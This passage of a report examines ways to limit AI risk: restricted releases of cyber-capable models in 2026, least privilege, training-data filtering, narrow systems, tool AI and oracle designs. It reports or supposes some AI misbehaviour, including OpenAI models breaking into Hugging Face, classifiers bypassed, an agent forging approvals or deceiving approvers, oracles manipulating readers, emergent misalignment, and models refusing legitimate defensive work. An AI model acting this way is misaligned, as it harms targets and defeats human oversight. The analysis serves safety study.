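The June memorandum strengthens the government's position further. It tells agencies to ensure that no company can block, disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system personnel depend on unless the government knows and approves. It also calls for quick access to models from several suppliers, which the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* describes as a hedge against any one of them becoming a choke point. Both measures have a sensible purpose, since a system that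 fails during an operation could get people killed, but they also make it easier to replace a supplier that insists on limits.

A limit set by law would apply whichever company won the contract. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that in June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee endorsed a draft that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. If it passed, the department could no longer drop that requirement by rewriting its own directive, though it would still have considerable room to decide what "appropriate" means.

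## Limits on who may use a model

A rule about what a model may be used for works only if users follow it or somebody catches them when they don't. Developers can also restrict access, which means letting only certain people use a model or some of its abilities. For example, a bank's security team might get a model that looks for flaws in software, while the public gets one that refuses to.

### From internal use to open weights

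Access can widen in five steps, though few models go through all of them.

| Step | Who can use the model | What the developer can still withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The developer's own staff | Everything, including the model itself |
| Named partners | Organisations the developer has picked | Each partner's access |
| Vetted users | Anyone who applies and passes the checks | Individual accounts, or the extra abilities they unlock |
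| General release with some abilities withheld | The public | Accounts, features, or the whole service |
| Open weights | Anyone who downloads the model | Nothing that people have already downloaded |

At the first four steps, the model stays on computers that the developer controls or rents, and outside users send it requests over the internet. The developer can close an account, tighten a filter or switch the model off for everyone. But it can't take back what the model has already produced, so a customer who obtained attack code still has it after losing the account.

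A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot take them back, because other people will keep their copies. They can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. But open weights also let a university study the model closely and a hospital run it without sending patients' records to another company.

In 2019, OpenAI popularized staged release with GPT-2, a language model it feared people would use to mass-produce fake news and spam. It published a small version in February, two larger ones over the following months, and the full model in November, which gave it time to look for misuse between releases. Because each version's weights were public, OpenAI could have stopped further releases but could not have recalled a version it had already published.

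Toby Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022) described an alternative in which the developer keeps the model and lets people use it, usually through an online service. This makes the model much harder to copy or alter. In the restricted releases of 2026, developers combined the two ideas by keeping their models and admitting users in stages.

### The restricted releases of 2026

The ability that prompted these restrictions was finding and exploiting flaws in software.

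| Model | Start of the limit | Who had access | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April | More than 40 organisations | About 150 more joined from June |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 9 June | A few trusted partners | Off from 12 June, then back on 26 June for a set of US organisations |
| Claude Fable 5 | 12 June | Nobody outside Anthropic | Back for everyone on 1 July |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26 June | About 20 customers approved by the government | Public on 9 July |
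| GPT-6 Astra (full cyber abilities) | Announced 1 September | A small group of testers | OpenAI planned to widen access gradually |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September | Trusted cybersecurity partners | General release on 13 October |

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview together with Project Glasswing, which lets selected organisations use the model to secure important software. The company argued that hackers could exploit a broad release, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026). Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the organisations that joined in June had to meet security requirements. They included energy, water and healthcare organisations in more than 15 countries, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic scales Project Glasswing to 150 partners across 15 countries*.

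Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5, the public version, has classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that appear to seek help with a cyberattack. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests as well, to leave a margin for error.

A developer can restrict access only as precisely as it can identify its users. Three days after Fable 5 was released, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to it for every foreign national, inside or outside the country. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) notes that this included its own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off all its customers, including Americans.

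The government had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify several software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) reports that Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risks that other public models didn't also pose. Fable 5 returned with a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupts ordinary programming work more often.

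OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to approved customers at the administration's request. An executive order earlier in June had set up a voluntary scheme under which the government could vet advanced models for up to 30 days before release. OpenAI did not name the customers and said this kind of government process should not become the long-term default, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation ran the review. OpenAI made "many changes" during the review, which ended with approval for a general release, according to Stan's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval* (2026).

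OpenAI planned to release GPT-6 Astra to the public but withhold its most advanced cyber abilities. The company had concluded that Astra reached OpenAI's "Critical" level because the model could find unknown flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*, reports that the testers with full access included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure. OpenAI said it would admit more users once it was confident that Astra could help defenders while reducing the potential for misuse.

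Google gave most people access to Gemini 4 Argon much sooner, but it restricted the version without cyber guardrails. Slashdot's *Google Launches Flagship AI Model Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that vetted defenders could still get this version after the general release, and that Google added hundreds of partners to the scheme. Under the conditions in Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, partners may use the model for tasks such as analysing malicious software, but only for defence or research. They must limit access to their security teams, require strong logins and track what each employee does.

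In late September, OpenAI cancelled the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra before any customer had the model. *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* (Mills, 2026) attributes the decision to security issues. Reuters reported that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests.

### The defenders' head start

The main argument for restricted access is that it gives defenders time. A software flaw is useful to an attacker only until someone fixes it and users install the fix. If defenders get a capable model first, they can find and fix flaws before attackers have anything as good. In July, Google DeepMind (2026) gave this reason for limiting another model, 3.5 Flash Cyber, to governments and trusted partners.

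The usefulness of a head start depends on how quickly defenders fix flaws. Suppose a water company's software has 20 serious flaws and its programmers can fix two a week. A ten-week head start gives them time to fix all 20, while a two-week head start leaves 16 unfixed. A head start of any length doesn't help if the programmers fix nothing.

Some defenders have used the time well. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in May that its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. The Firefox repairs are better evidence than the larger total, because finding a flaw does not by itself make anyone safer.

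Progress has been much slower in open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain. By 22 May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic pointed out that many reports were recent, and that the industry usually allows 90 days before making a flaw public. But it also said that maintainers were overloaded and that some had asked it to report flaws more slowly.

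By November, those 90 days had passed for everything reported in May. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings on Anthropic's public list, of which only 217 were marked as fixed. Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes. VulnCheck, which sells security data, also found that the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports.

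These figures probably make the project look worse than it is. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that the list covers only open-source software, so it omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly repair in their own products. The list also counts suspected flaws, and by May Anthropic had reported only a small share of those to maintainers. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many repairs the head start has produced. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, complained that Anthropic expected people to trust it without seeing the details.

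Checking and repairing flaws now seems to be harder than finding them. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe a GitHub and Microsoft pilot in which staff reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six open-source projects. More flaws can be repaired when somebody takes on that work. Red Hat, a software company owned by IBM, had fixed 400 open-source flaws through its Lightwell project by October, according to Poireault (2026) in *Red Hat’s Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities*.

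Defenders may not always need the restricted model. Anthropic's customers used Claude Opus 4.7, which was on general sale, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. They could work quickly because they were mostly repairing their own code.

The shortest restrictions gave defenders very little time. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon were each limited to selected users for 13 days before general release, while serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took an average of two weeks to patch. A restriction that short makes more sense as a final safety check than as a head start for defenders. Withholding a model's cyber abilities after release can preserve the defenders' lead for longer, provided that the safeguards blocking those abilities hold and nobody else releases an equally capable model without them.

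### Open-weight rivals and leaks

Another developer will probably release a comparable model with open weights. The Singapore group estimates that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones on common benchmarks, depending on the ability tested. If that holds for cyberattacks, an open-weight model as skilled as Mythos Preview will arrive between July 2026 and April 2027, and no developer could stop attackers from using it by closing their accounts.

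A delay of a few months can still prevent a lot of harm if people use it for repairs. Mozilla can send a new version of Firefox to most of its users within days. But a hospital scanner that runs ten-year-old software may never get an update, which would leave it about as vulnerable after a year's delay as before. The hospital would do better to use the delay to disconnect the scanner from the internet or replace it.

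Restrictions can hurt the people they are supposed to help. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models in its defence, but they refused. Forlini reports that it turned to a Chinese open-source model instead. In *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, Fried (2026) reports that OpenAI also conceded that its limits on Astra would block some legitimate defensive work. Vetting is meant to solve this by giving defenders a less restricted version, but it helps only those who have passed the checks before an attack begins.

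Outsiders can also get at a restricted model's abilities. They may bypass its safeguards, use an employee's login or steal the model itself. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model's safeguards fully secure. Adding partners makes unauthorised access more likely. If 200 organisations each give 20 employees access, the developer is relying on 4,000 people to protect their passwords.

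Unauthorized access to a model is much less serious than theft of its weights. Anthropic can close an account when it finds that someone has misused it, and it keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days partly to investigate misuse. But someone who steals the weights can run the model in private for as long as they like. Developers who restrict access therefore need to guard the weights especially well, since a theft would turn a limited release into a nearly open one.

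### The people on the inside

Limits on customers don't restrict the developer's own use. Google's employees had been using Gemini 4 Argon for weeks before the first outside partners got it, and many used it on their hardest coding and research problems. GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the Hugging Face break-in the same month it passed the government's review for public release. The model ran inside OpenAI without its public safeguards, which made it more dangerous there than outside the company.

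A developer has to use a model to find out whether it is safe to release, and a few hundred employees are easier to watch than millions of customers. This justifies some internal use, but that use still needs supervision. Delaying a release prolongs the period in which only the developer has the model, and staff may be using it to build the next one. The developer has to rely on confinement and monitoring during this period, because limits on access can't cover it.

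Whoever chooses the customers also gains power over them. A bank with early access to a strong model can repair its systems while its competitors wait, and it may find other profitable uses for the model. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, objected that the administration was deciding company by company who got GPT-5.6 Sol. "No law. No process. No oversight," she said. Foreign organisations also worry that Washington could cut them off overnight, as the June order showed it could.

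If a model is too dangerous to give to everyone, someone has to choose who gets it, and it makes sense to start with organisations whose failure would hurt the most people. Time limits reduce the advantage to those admitted, which lasted less than two weeks in Sol's case. Published criteria would also help. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent process set by statute and based on technical facts. Then a rejected company could at least find out why and challenge the decision.

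## Leaving out abilities, knowledge and permissions

Limits on who may use a model matter less if the model can't do much harm, whoever uses it. A developer can try to achieve this by building a narrow system, which performs well on a small, stated set of tasks and poorly or not at all on others. A chess program is narrow, but a general chatbot used only for chess is not, because it can still do other tasks, such as writing a letter.

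*Monotropic Artificial Intelligence* (Leitão Filho, Barros Filho and colleagues, 2026) sets four conditions for a narrow language model. Its developer must deliberately restrict the training data to one field, accept poor performance elsewhere, take the data from a validated source such as a physics simulation, and make the model predictable inside its field and openly incompetent outside it. The paper's example, Mini-Enedina, analyses how beams behave under load. It has 37.5 million parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. Ideally, it would say it couldn't help with anything else, but getting models to recognise their own incompetence is still a research problem.

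Developers can limit a system's permissions, its knowledge or its intelligence. A pharmacy that wants an AI to answer customers' questions can deny it access to the ordering system, choose a model whose training data left out chemical weapons, or choose one too weak to work out how to make them. These limits fail in different ways. An employee can grant a permission in seconds, a web search can supply missing knowledge, and the pharmacy may replace the weak model with a stronger one next year.

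### Permissions and autonomy

Under least privilege, an old rule in computer security, each person or program gets only the access its task requires. A company that uses an AI agent to sort invoices lists the actions the agent needs, allows those and blocks everything else. The agent can read one folder and move files within it, but it can't open the payroll or send email. Unlike a written rule about the agent's purpose, these limits work even if the agent ignores its instructions, as long as it can't get around them.

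Permissions that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. An agent that can both read a company's mail and write to strangers could leak any message, so whoever grants a permission has to consider the ones the agent already has.

Autonomy is a separate design choice. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines it as how far designers intend an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and names five levels after the user's role. The examples here are about an imaginary shop that needs a new supplier.

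| Level | User's role | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user runs the search and asks the agent to summarise a price list |
| 2 | Collaborator | The user and the agent divide up the work, and the user can take over any part |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent runs the search and asks whether price or speed matters more |
| 4 | Approver | The agent chooses a supplier and asks the user to approve the order |
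| 5 | Observer | The agent places the order while the user watches |

The same model with the same tools could work at any of these levels of autonomy. An agent that can use only a calculator may run unsupervised all night and do little damage. An agent with access to the shop's bank account is more dangerous even if it asks before every payment, because the owner may approve a bad one. Low autonomy therefore doesn't replace least privilege.

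### Intelligence, knowledge and control

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, argues that permissions and knowledge are better targets than intelligence. Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, models an AI's impact as:

Impact = IKC + KC + C

I is intelligence, which here means skill at choosing which ideas to test. K is the knowledge the system can use for the task, and C is control, meaning the actions it can carry out. Each ranges from 0 to 1. The term IKC covers discovering something new and acting on it, KC covers following a known recipe, and C alone covers harm that needs only access, as when a ruler of ordinary ability inherits an army.

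Control appears in every term, so halving it halves the total. If intelligence (I) is 0.8, knowledge (K) is 0.5 and control (C) is 0.4, the impact is 0.16 + 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.76. Halving control reduces the impact to 0.38, while halving knowledge reduces it to 0.58 and halving intelligence reduces it only to 0.68.

This ranking follows from the formula, which Luuk chose for simplicity and describes as an accounting device rather than a measured law. The formula also doesn't show that a system may use its intelligence to gain control, as OpenAI's models did when they broke into Hugging Face. Luuk counts such a break-in as an increase in control, which is consistent, but it means that limiting intelligence can also limit control.

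### How much faster a more intelligent system works

Luuk also estimates how much intelligence speeds up discovery. Imagine an agent that looks for a new drug by testing one compound at a time. With probability b, it picks the best compound available, which works. Otherwise it picks at random, and a fraction r of the compounds work. The chance that its next test succeeds is therefore:

b + (1 − b)r

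On average, the agent needs 1 divided by this number of tests to find a compound that works. For two agents with intelligence b1 and b2, the ratio of their waiting times is:

M = [b1 + (1 − b1)r] / [b2 + (1 − b2)r]

Suppose b1 is 0.9, b2 is 0.1, and one compound in twenty works, so r is 0.05. The stronger agent succeeds with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.905 and needs about 1.1 tests on average. The weaker agent succeeds with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.145 and needs about 6.9. The stronger agent is therefore about 6.2 times as fast, so M is about 6.2. As working compounds become rarer, M rises towards a limit of 0.9/0.1 = 9. If every compound works, M is 1 because both agents succeed on the first test, whatever their intelligence.

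Even a perfect agent has to run one test, so if each test is a six-week animal study, it can't produce a new drug within days. The stronger agent is still much faster, taking nearly seven weeks on average while the weaker one takes about 41.

The ceiling of 9 depends entirely on the two values of b, which Luuk did not measure for any real system. Against an agent with b = 0.009, the ceiling would be 100. The formula also assumes that a test takes equally long for both agents, although the more intelligent one might invent a quicker test. Luuk replies that somebody would first have to validate the new test, but accepts that later tests could then be much faster.

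Luuk then simulated agents working through a large set of ideas, some of which they could test only after others had succeeded. In some runs, ten important ideas required authorisation, so testing them took 20 times as long in a digital setting and five times as long in a physical one. The table gives average times over 100 runs, in units where an ordinary digital test takes 1 and an ordinary physical test takes 100.

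| Setting | Ordinary agent (b = 0.1) | Superintelligent agent (b = 0.9) | Speed advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital, no authorisation | 90 | 10.5 | 8.6 times |
| Digital, ten authorisation steps | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 times |
| Physical, no authorisation | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 times |
| Physical, ten authorisation steps | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 times |

Luuk concludes that authorisation slows superintelligent agents disproportionately, which is true in percentage terms. In the digital setting, the superintelligent agent takes almost five times as long with authorisation, and the ordinary one about 1.6 times as long. But the steps add more time for the ordinary agent, 56 units against 41. The percentage increase is larger for the superintelligent agent because it was much faster to begin with, so the delay reduces its relative speed advantage.

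The simulated agents also can't evade the authorisation steps, whereas a real one might forge an approval or deceive the person who gives it. Luuk would address this by dividing authority among several people and using separate channels, so that deceiving one employee isn't enough.

Purely digital work is the main exception to Luuk's argument about slow experiments. Even with authorisation, the superintelligent agent finishes the digital task about 19 times as fast as it finishes the physical task without restrictions. An agent that moves money or reconfigures a cloud service could do damage before anyone reacted. Luuk therefore recommends putting "physics in the loop" for the most important digital actions. For example, a bank might require two employees to turn physical keys before any transfer above a million pounds. The delay would inconvenience some customers, and Luuk acknowledges that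 commercial pressure tends to erode such delays.

### The case for limiting intelligence after all

Luuk's figures show that limiting intelligence can cause a longer delay than requiring authorisation. In the digital setting, adding authorisation steps raises the superintelligent agent's time from 10.5 units to 51.5, while replacing that agent with the ordinary one raises the time to 90. The difference is much larger in the physical setting, where the superintelligent agent takes 1,846 units with authorisation and the ordinary agent takes 8,753.

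Luuk accepts that lower intelligence delays progress in every scenario but still prefers the other limits. If an AI improves itself very quickly, its operators can't reduce its intelligence in time, and if it improves slowly, limits on control and knowledge have time to work. This objection is weak if developers limit intelligence in advance by not training a stronger model, just as they have to put authorisation steps in place beforehand.

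Luuk's other objections, including Bostrom's points about lost usefulness and less restrained rivals, are stronger. A weak system can also do great harm if it has a recipe and the necessary access, so limiting intelligence should be combined with other safeguards rather than abandoned. Luuk concedes that if every complex system has a flaw that a superintelligence would quickly find and exploit, limits on control are futile and only alignment remains. Even then, keeping AI below that level of intelligence would also help.

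### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it processes an enormous collection of text. Data filtering means removing text about dangerous subjects from that collection before pretraining begins.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and removed text related to biological weapons from the training data of some. Software flagged any document containing at least two terms from a list. The stricter filter deleted every flagged document, about 8% of the main collection. A milder version used a small AI classifier to keep some of the flagged documents that were harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

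The researchers then tested the models on questions that are a fairly harmless proxy for knowledge about biological weapons. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original multiple-choice test, so they removed questions that models could guess. When the models had to assess each answer without seeing the alternatives, the filtered models did no better than chance. They showed no apparent loss in unrelated subjects.

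Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further, so the team also tried to teach the filtered models what the filtering had left out. The models resisted up to 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words), over ten times as much training as models with safeguards added after pretraining could withstand.

Reversing the safeguard still takes little computing. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that it would cost less than $100 for somebody who already had suitable data. Getting the data may be harder. O'Brien and colleagues note that the stand-in documents and questions cost over $200,000 to produce, and a truly dangerous collection would probably need rarer expertise.

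A filtered model can also use information that somebody gives it. The filtered models did well when the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer, so a search engine could make up for much of what the filter removed. This can help a developer that keeps its model on its own computers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving a database of sensitive knowledge only to trusted users. A vaccine laboratory could then use the same model as the public, but with access to the database.

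### Larger models and mixed results

Filtering training data may work better as models grow. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to remove medical knowledge because their models were too small to have dangerous abilities. They filtered individual words and phrases as well as whole documents. Filtering at this finer level can matter because models learn from fragments. GPT-2, for example, picked up some French from stray phrases in English documents.

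The largest model had 1.8 billion parameters. Removing words and phrases from its training data made it as weak at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. Removing whole documents had a much smaller effect, making it as weak as an unfiltered model trained with about one-thirtieth of the computing. The filtered models scored around chance on medical exam questions, and one answered that bone cysts "are a type of bacteria". They were slightly worse at biology but no worse at subjects further from medicine.

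These models are tiny by current standards, and filtering seems to have had little effect on OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss. The company reduced the biology data for gpt-oss, but not in the same way for o4-mini, which performed similarly on general tests. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that gpt-oss was no worse at biology than the comparison with o4-mini would predict.

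Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, suggest that the details of the filter may explain such differences. These details are hard to check because developers often don't publish how much data they removed. The evidence so far suggests that filtering works better for an entire field of science than for a niche topic or a tendency such as rudeness. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. But removing an entire field also removes its benefits, so a model trained without virology data is little help to somebody developing a vaccine. In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge, and Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can separate the two uses.

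A strong enough model might also infer what its training left out, as Bostrom warned. Luuk replies that conclusions about the physical world still need to be confirmed. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964, for example, but did not detect it until 2012. This reply is more convincing for new discoveries than for facts filtered out of the training data, because people have already tested those facts.

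### Removing knowledge after training

Unlearning is meant to remove knowledge that a model has already acquired. It saves the developer from having to train a new model, but it has a weaker record than filtering. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes tests in which existing methods mostly obscured knowledge instead of removing it.

Further training can therefore bring the knowledge back quickly. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, overcoming a leading unlearning method took only about one-thirteenth as much retraining as overcoming their best filter.

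Methods applied after training can still add some protection. O'Brien and colleagues combined filtering with circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text. Unlike filtering alone, circuit breaking made it harder for models to use dangerous information they were given. But no defence they tested withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the information.

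### Bounded AI and specialist superintelligence

Some researchers hope to combine these limits in a bounded AI, which would be good enough at one job to be valuable but too weak in other ways to cause a disaster that people couldn't stop. AlphaFold is an existing example. The limits have to cover the tools a bounded AI can use as well as the model itself.

Leaving out dangerous abilities is easiest when they have little to do with the useful ones, and much harder when the two overlap. A program that predicts the weather doesn't need the ability to manipulate people, but in drug discovery the useful and dangerous abilities overlap.

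A more ambitious version is domain-specific superintelligence, which would far exceed human ability but only in one field. Mustafa Suleyman proposed something close to this as chief executive of Microsoft AI, in the company's essay *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*. He favours systems that work within set limits on particular problems, such as medical diagnosis and clean energy. If this works, people could get better medicine without anyone having to build a system that can do everything.

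The proposal assumes that developers can build a specialized AI without first building a general one. That is realistic for predicting protein shapes, but less so for a medical AI that has to question patients, read their notes and explain their treatment. Developers usually give an AI those skills by training it on text about almost everything. Leitão Filho and colleagues count a general model retrained on one field as only weakly restricted. A safer arrangement might be a narrow diagnostic program that gives its results to a doctor, who then talks to the patient.

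Specialist systems may also have a commercial advantage. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) argues that a system which devotes limited computing to a few tasks should outperform one that spreads it over many. If this is right, developers would have a reason to build specialists even if they cared nothing about safety. However, the paper's ultimate goal is AI that can quickly learn to surpass people at anything important. A payroll system that could quickly teach itself hacking would not be narrow in a way that helps with containment.

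### Narrow systems that are still dangerous

Limiting a model to a narrow subject does little to prevent misuse. Protein language models, for example, learn patterns in the sequences of building blocks that make up proteins. A model that predicts how mutations affect a virus could help researchers prepare for more dangerous strains, but it could also help somebody design one. Developers often release such models with open weights, and the models are small enough to modify and share easily.

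Some developers filter the training data for these models too. The data for Evo 2, which works with genetic sequences, left out viruses known to infect people, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). Maiwald and colleagues tested how well such filtering works by training protein models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters on data with and without viral proteins.

Filtering made the larger models worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viruses but barely changed their performance on other proteins. From the smallest model to the largest, accuracy on viral mutations rose only 36% as much with filtering as without it, while accuracy on other mutations rose 99% as much. However, most of the loss came from one family of viruses, and performance on some others hardly changed. Even in the largest model, further training restored the missing ability for about $80 of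 computing, which is another reason to keep screening DNA orders.

Narrow training can also have broad effects. In 2025, Jan Betley and co-authors trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user. When they then asked the model a selected set of questions unrelated to code, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, including some claiming that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers to those questions. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. It did not appear when the users in the training examples had asked for insecure code for a computer security class, which suggests that the apparent intent mattered as well as the code.

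This is a risk for specialists made by retraining a general model, because the model keeps its other abilities and may start using them differently. A company that retrains a general model to write code should therefore also test how it answers questions about money, medicine and people. Researchers at OpenAI found later in 2025 that training on a few hundred harmless examples could reverse the effect, but someone has to notice the problem first. Mini-Enedina is at much less risk because it can only discuss beams.

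## AI that answers questions and does not act

A designer can give an AI broad knowledge and still leave all action to people. A tool AI informs or assists a person, who decides what to do and does it. An oracle only answers questions. A non-agentic predictor estimates probabilities, and its designers try to build it without aims of its own.

One system can fit all of these descriptions, but they offer different assurances. An oracle is defined only by its output, so it might still have aims and choose answers that lead people to further them. A non-agentic predictor would have no aims, if its designers succeeded.

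### Tool AI and the search for plans

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed tool AI in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with superintelligent AI. He agreed that superintelligent agents would be dangerous but thought nobody needed to build them. According to an entry on the forum LessWrong, his example was Google Maps, which calculates a route and shows it to the driver but doesn't drive the car.

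As Karnofsky defines them, a tool and an agent both calculate which action would best achieve a stated aim. The agent then carries out that action, while the tool describes it to the user, along with its likely effects and some alternatives.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Singularity Institute, replied that a search for good plans can itself produce dangerous ones. Google Maps searches only through routes, and most routes are harmless. A program that looks for ways to end malaria could search through anything people can do. If it ranks plans only by how many cases would remain, the top plan may be to poison every wetland in Africa, which would do as much damage if people carried it out as if an AI agent did.

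People can refuse such a plan if they understand it, but Armstrong (2012), in *Tools versus agents*, doubts that they would always understand it. A real plan might involve funding one laboratory, emailing one politician and typing a long series of computer commands, so the user would have to rely on the tool's summary. Comparing several summaries wouldn't help much, because the user wouldn't know what they were summaries of. Armstrong also points out that a plan people would abandon halfway is a poor way to achieve anything, so a tool looking for effective plans would avoid some terrible ones but favour those that people won't want to stop until it is too late.

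How serious this is depends on what the program maximises. Suppose an engineer asks for a plan for a sturdy bridge. The program could rate each plan by how sturdy the bridge would be if built, or by the chance that a sturdy bridge will exist once the engineer has read the plan. Only the second method rewards persuasion, because it gives a sound plan a low score if the engineer is likely to reject it. Armstrong also assumes that the program is superintelligent. If it is weaker, the engineer may be able to check its calculations and ignore its summary.

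### Oracles with no reason to manipulate

Even an oracle that only makes forecasts may gain by influencing its readers. Suppose it earns a reward for each correct forecast, and someone asks whether a bank will fail. A confident "yes" could frighten customers into withdrawing their money, which would make the forecast come true.

Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed two ways to avoid this in *Good and Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017). The first is the counterfactual oracle, which earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer:

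1. The oracle writes its answer where nobody can see it yet.
2. A random device decides whether to erase the answer, say with a probability of 1%.
3. If the device erases it, no person ever reads it. A program later compares it with what actually happened and rewards the oracle for accuracy.
4. If the device doesn't erase it, people read the answer and the oracle gets no reward.

The oracle's expected reward is therefore:

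0.01 × (accuracy when nobody reads the answer) + 0.99 × 0

Readers could influence only the second term, which is zero whatever they do, so the oracle gains nothing by frightening or flattering them. If the bank has a 10% chance of failing when nobody reads the forecast and a 60% chance after a public warning, the oracle's best answer is 10%.

That answer describes a world in which nobody read it, which hardly matters for a forecast of tomorrow's rain but matters a lot for one that readers will act on. The design also works only for questions whose answers a program can later score without human help, which excludes "How should we cure Alzheimer's disease?" The oracle learns slowly because a thousand questions produce only about ten rewards. The operators also have to be careful after an erasure, because if they put the same question to a second oracle and read its answer, the first oracle's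 forecast has to account for what they do as a result.

The second design is the low-bandwidth oracle, which picks its answer from a short list. A hospital might list eight drugs that its doctors already consider safe for a patient and ask which one to try first. The oracle receives a reward if the patient recovers, and later questions don't affect this reward. It can't write a persuasive message, because it only outputs a number from one to eight. It also can't gain by giving a bad answer now to get more influence later.

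Unlike the counterfactual oracle, an oracle that picks from a fixed list can answer questions whose outcome depends on people following its advice. But someone has to write the list and make sure every option is safe, and the oracle can never suggest a drug that isn't on the list. As with any limit on output, a hundred of these choices could together carry a short message if the oracle had a reason to send one, so it matters that the reward covers each question separately.

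Both designs assume that the oracle pursues the reward its designers defined, but training doesn't guarantee this. An AI can learn an aim that produces good behaviour in training but different behaviour later, and an oracle with the wrong aim might still have a reason to manipulate people.

### Many services instead of one agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed comprehensive AI services, in which many systems each do a limited task with limited time and resources. Together, they could do everything people want from a general AI. Some would develop new services, so AI could improve quickly without any single system rewriting itself.

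A city planning a railway, for example, might use one AI service to forecast passenger numbers, another to draft routes, a third to estimate costs and a fourth to check the others' work for mistakes. The planners would choose the route. None of the services would aim to get the railway built.

The usual reply is that a combination of services may act as an agent even if none of its parts does. Suppose the city connects the services to save time. The route goes straight to a service that buys land. If an owner refuses to sell, another service automatically orders a new route. Together, the services work toward building the railway over many steps and get around people who stand in the way.

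This reply is compatible with Drexler's argument that comprehensive services neither require such an agent nor inevitably lead to one. Whether an agent appears depends on how people connect the services. These connections are much easier to inspect than the inside of a neural network, and the city could require a planner to approve every land purchase. But connections that remove a person from the process also make it faster, so the city has a reason to keep adding them.

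The services may also be less separate than they look. If the same general model drafts the routes, estimates the costs and checks the results, it may make the same mistake at each step, in which case the fourth service adds little protection.

### Theories and probabilities

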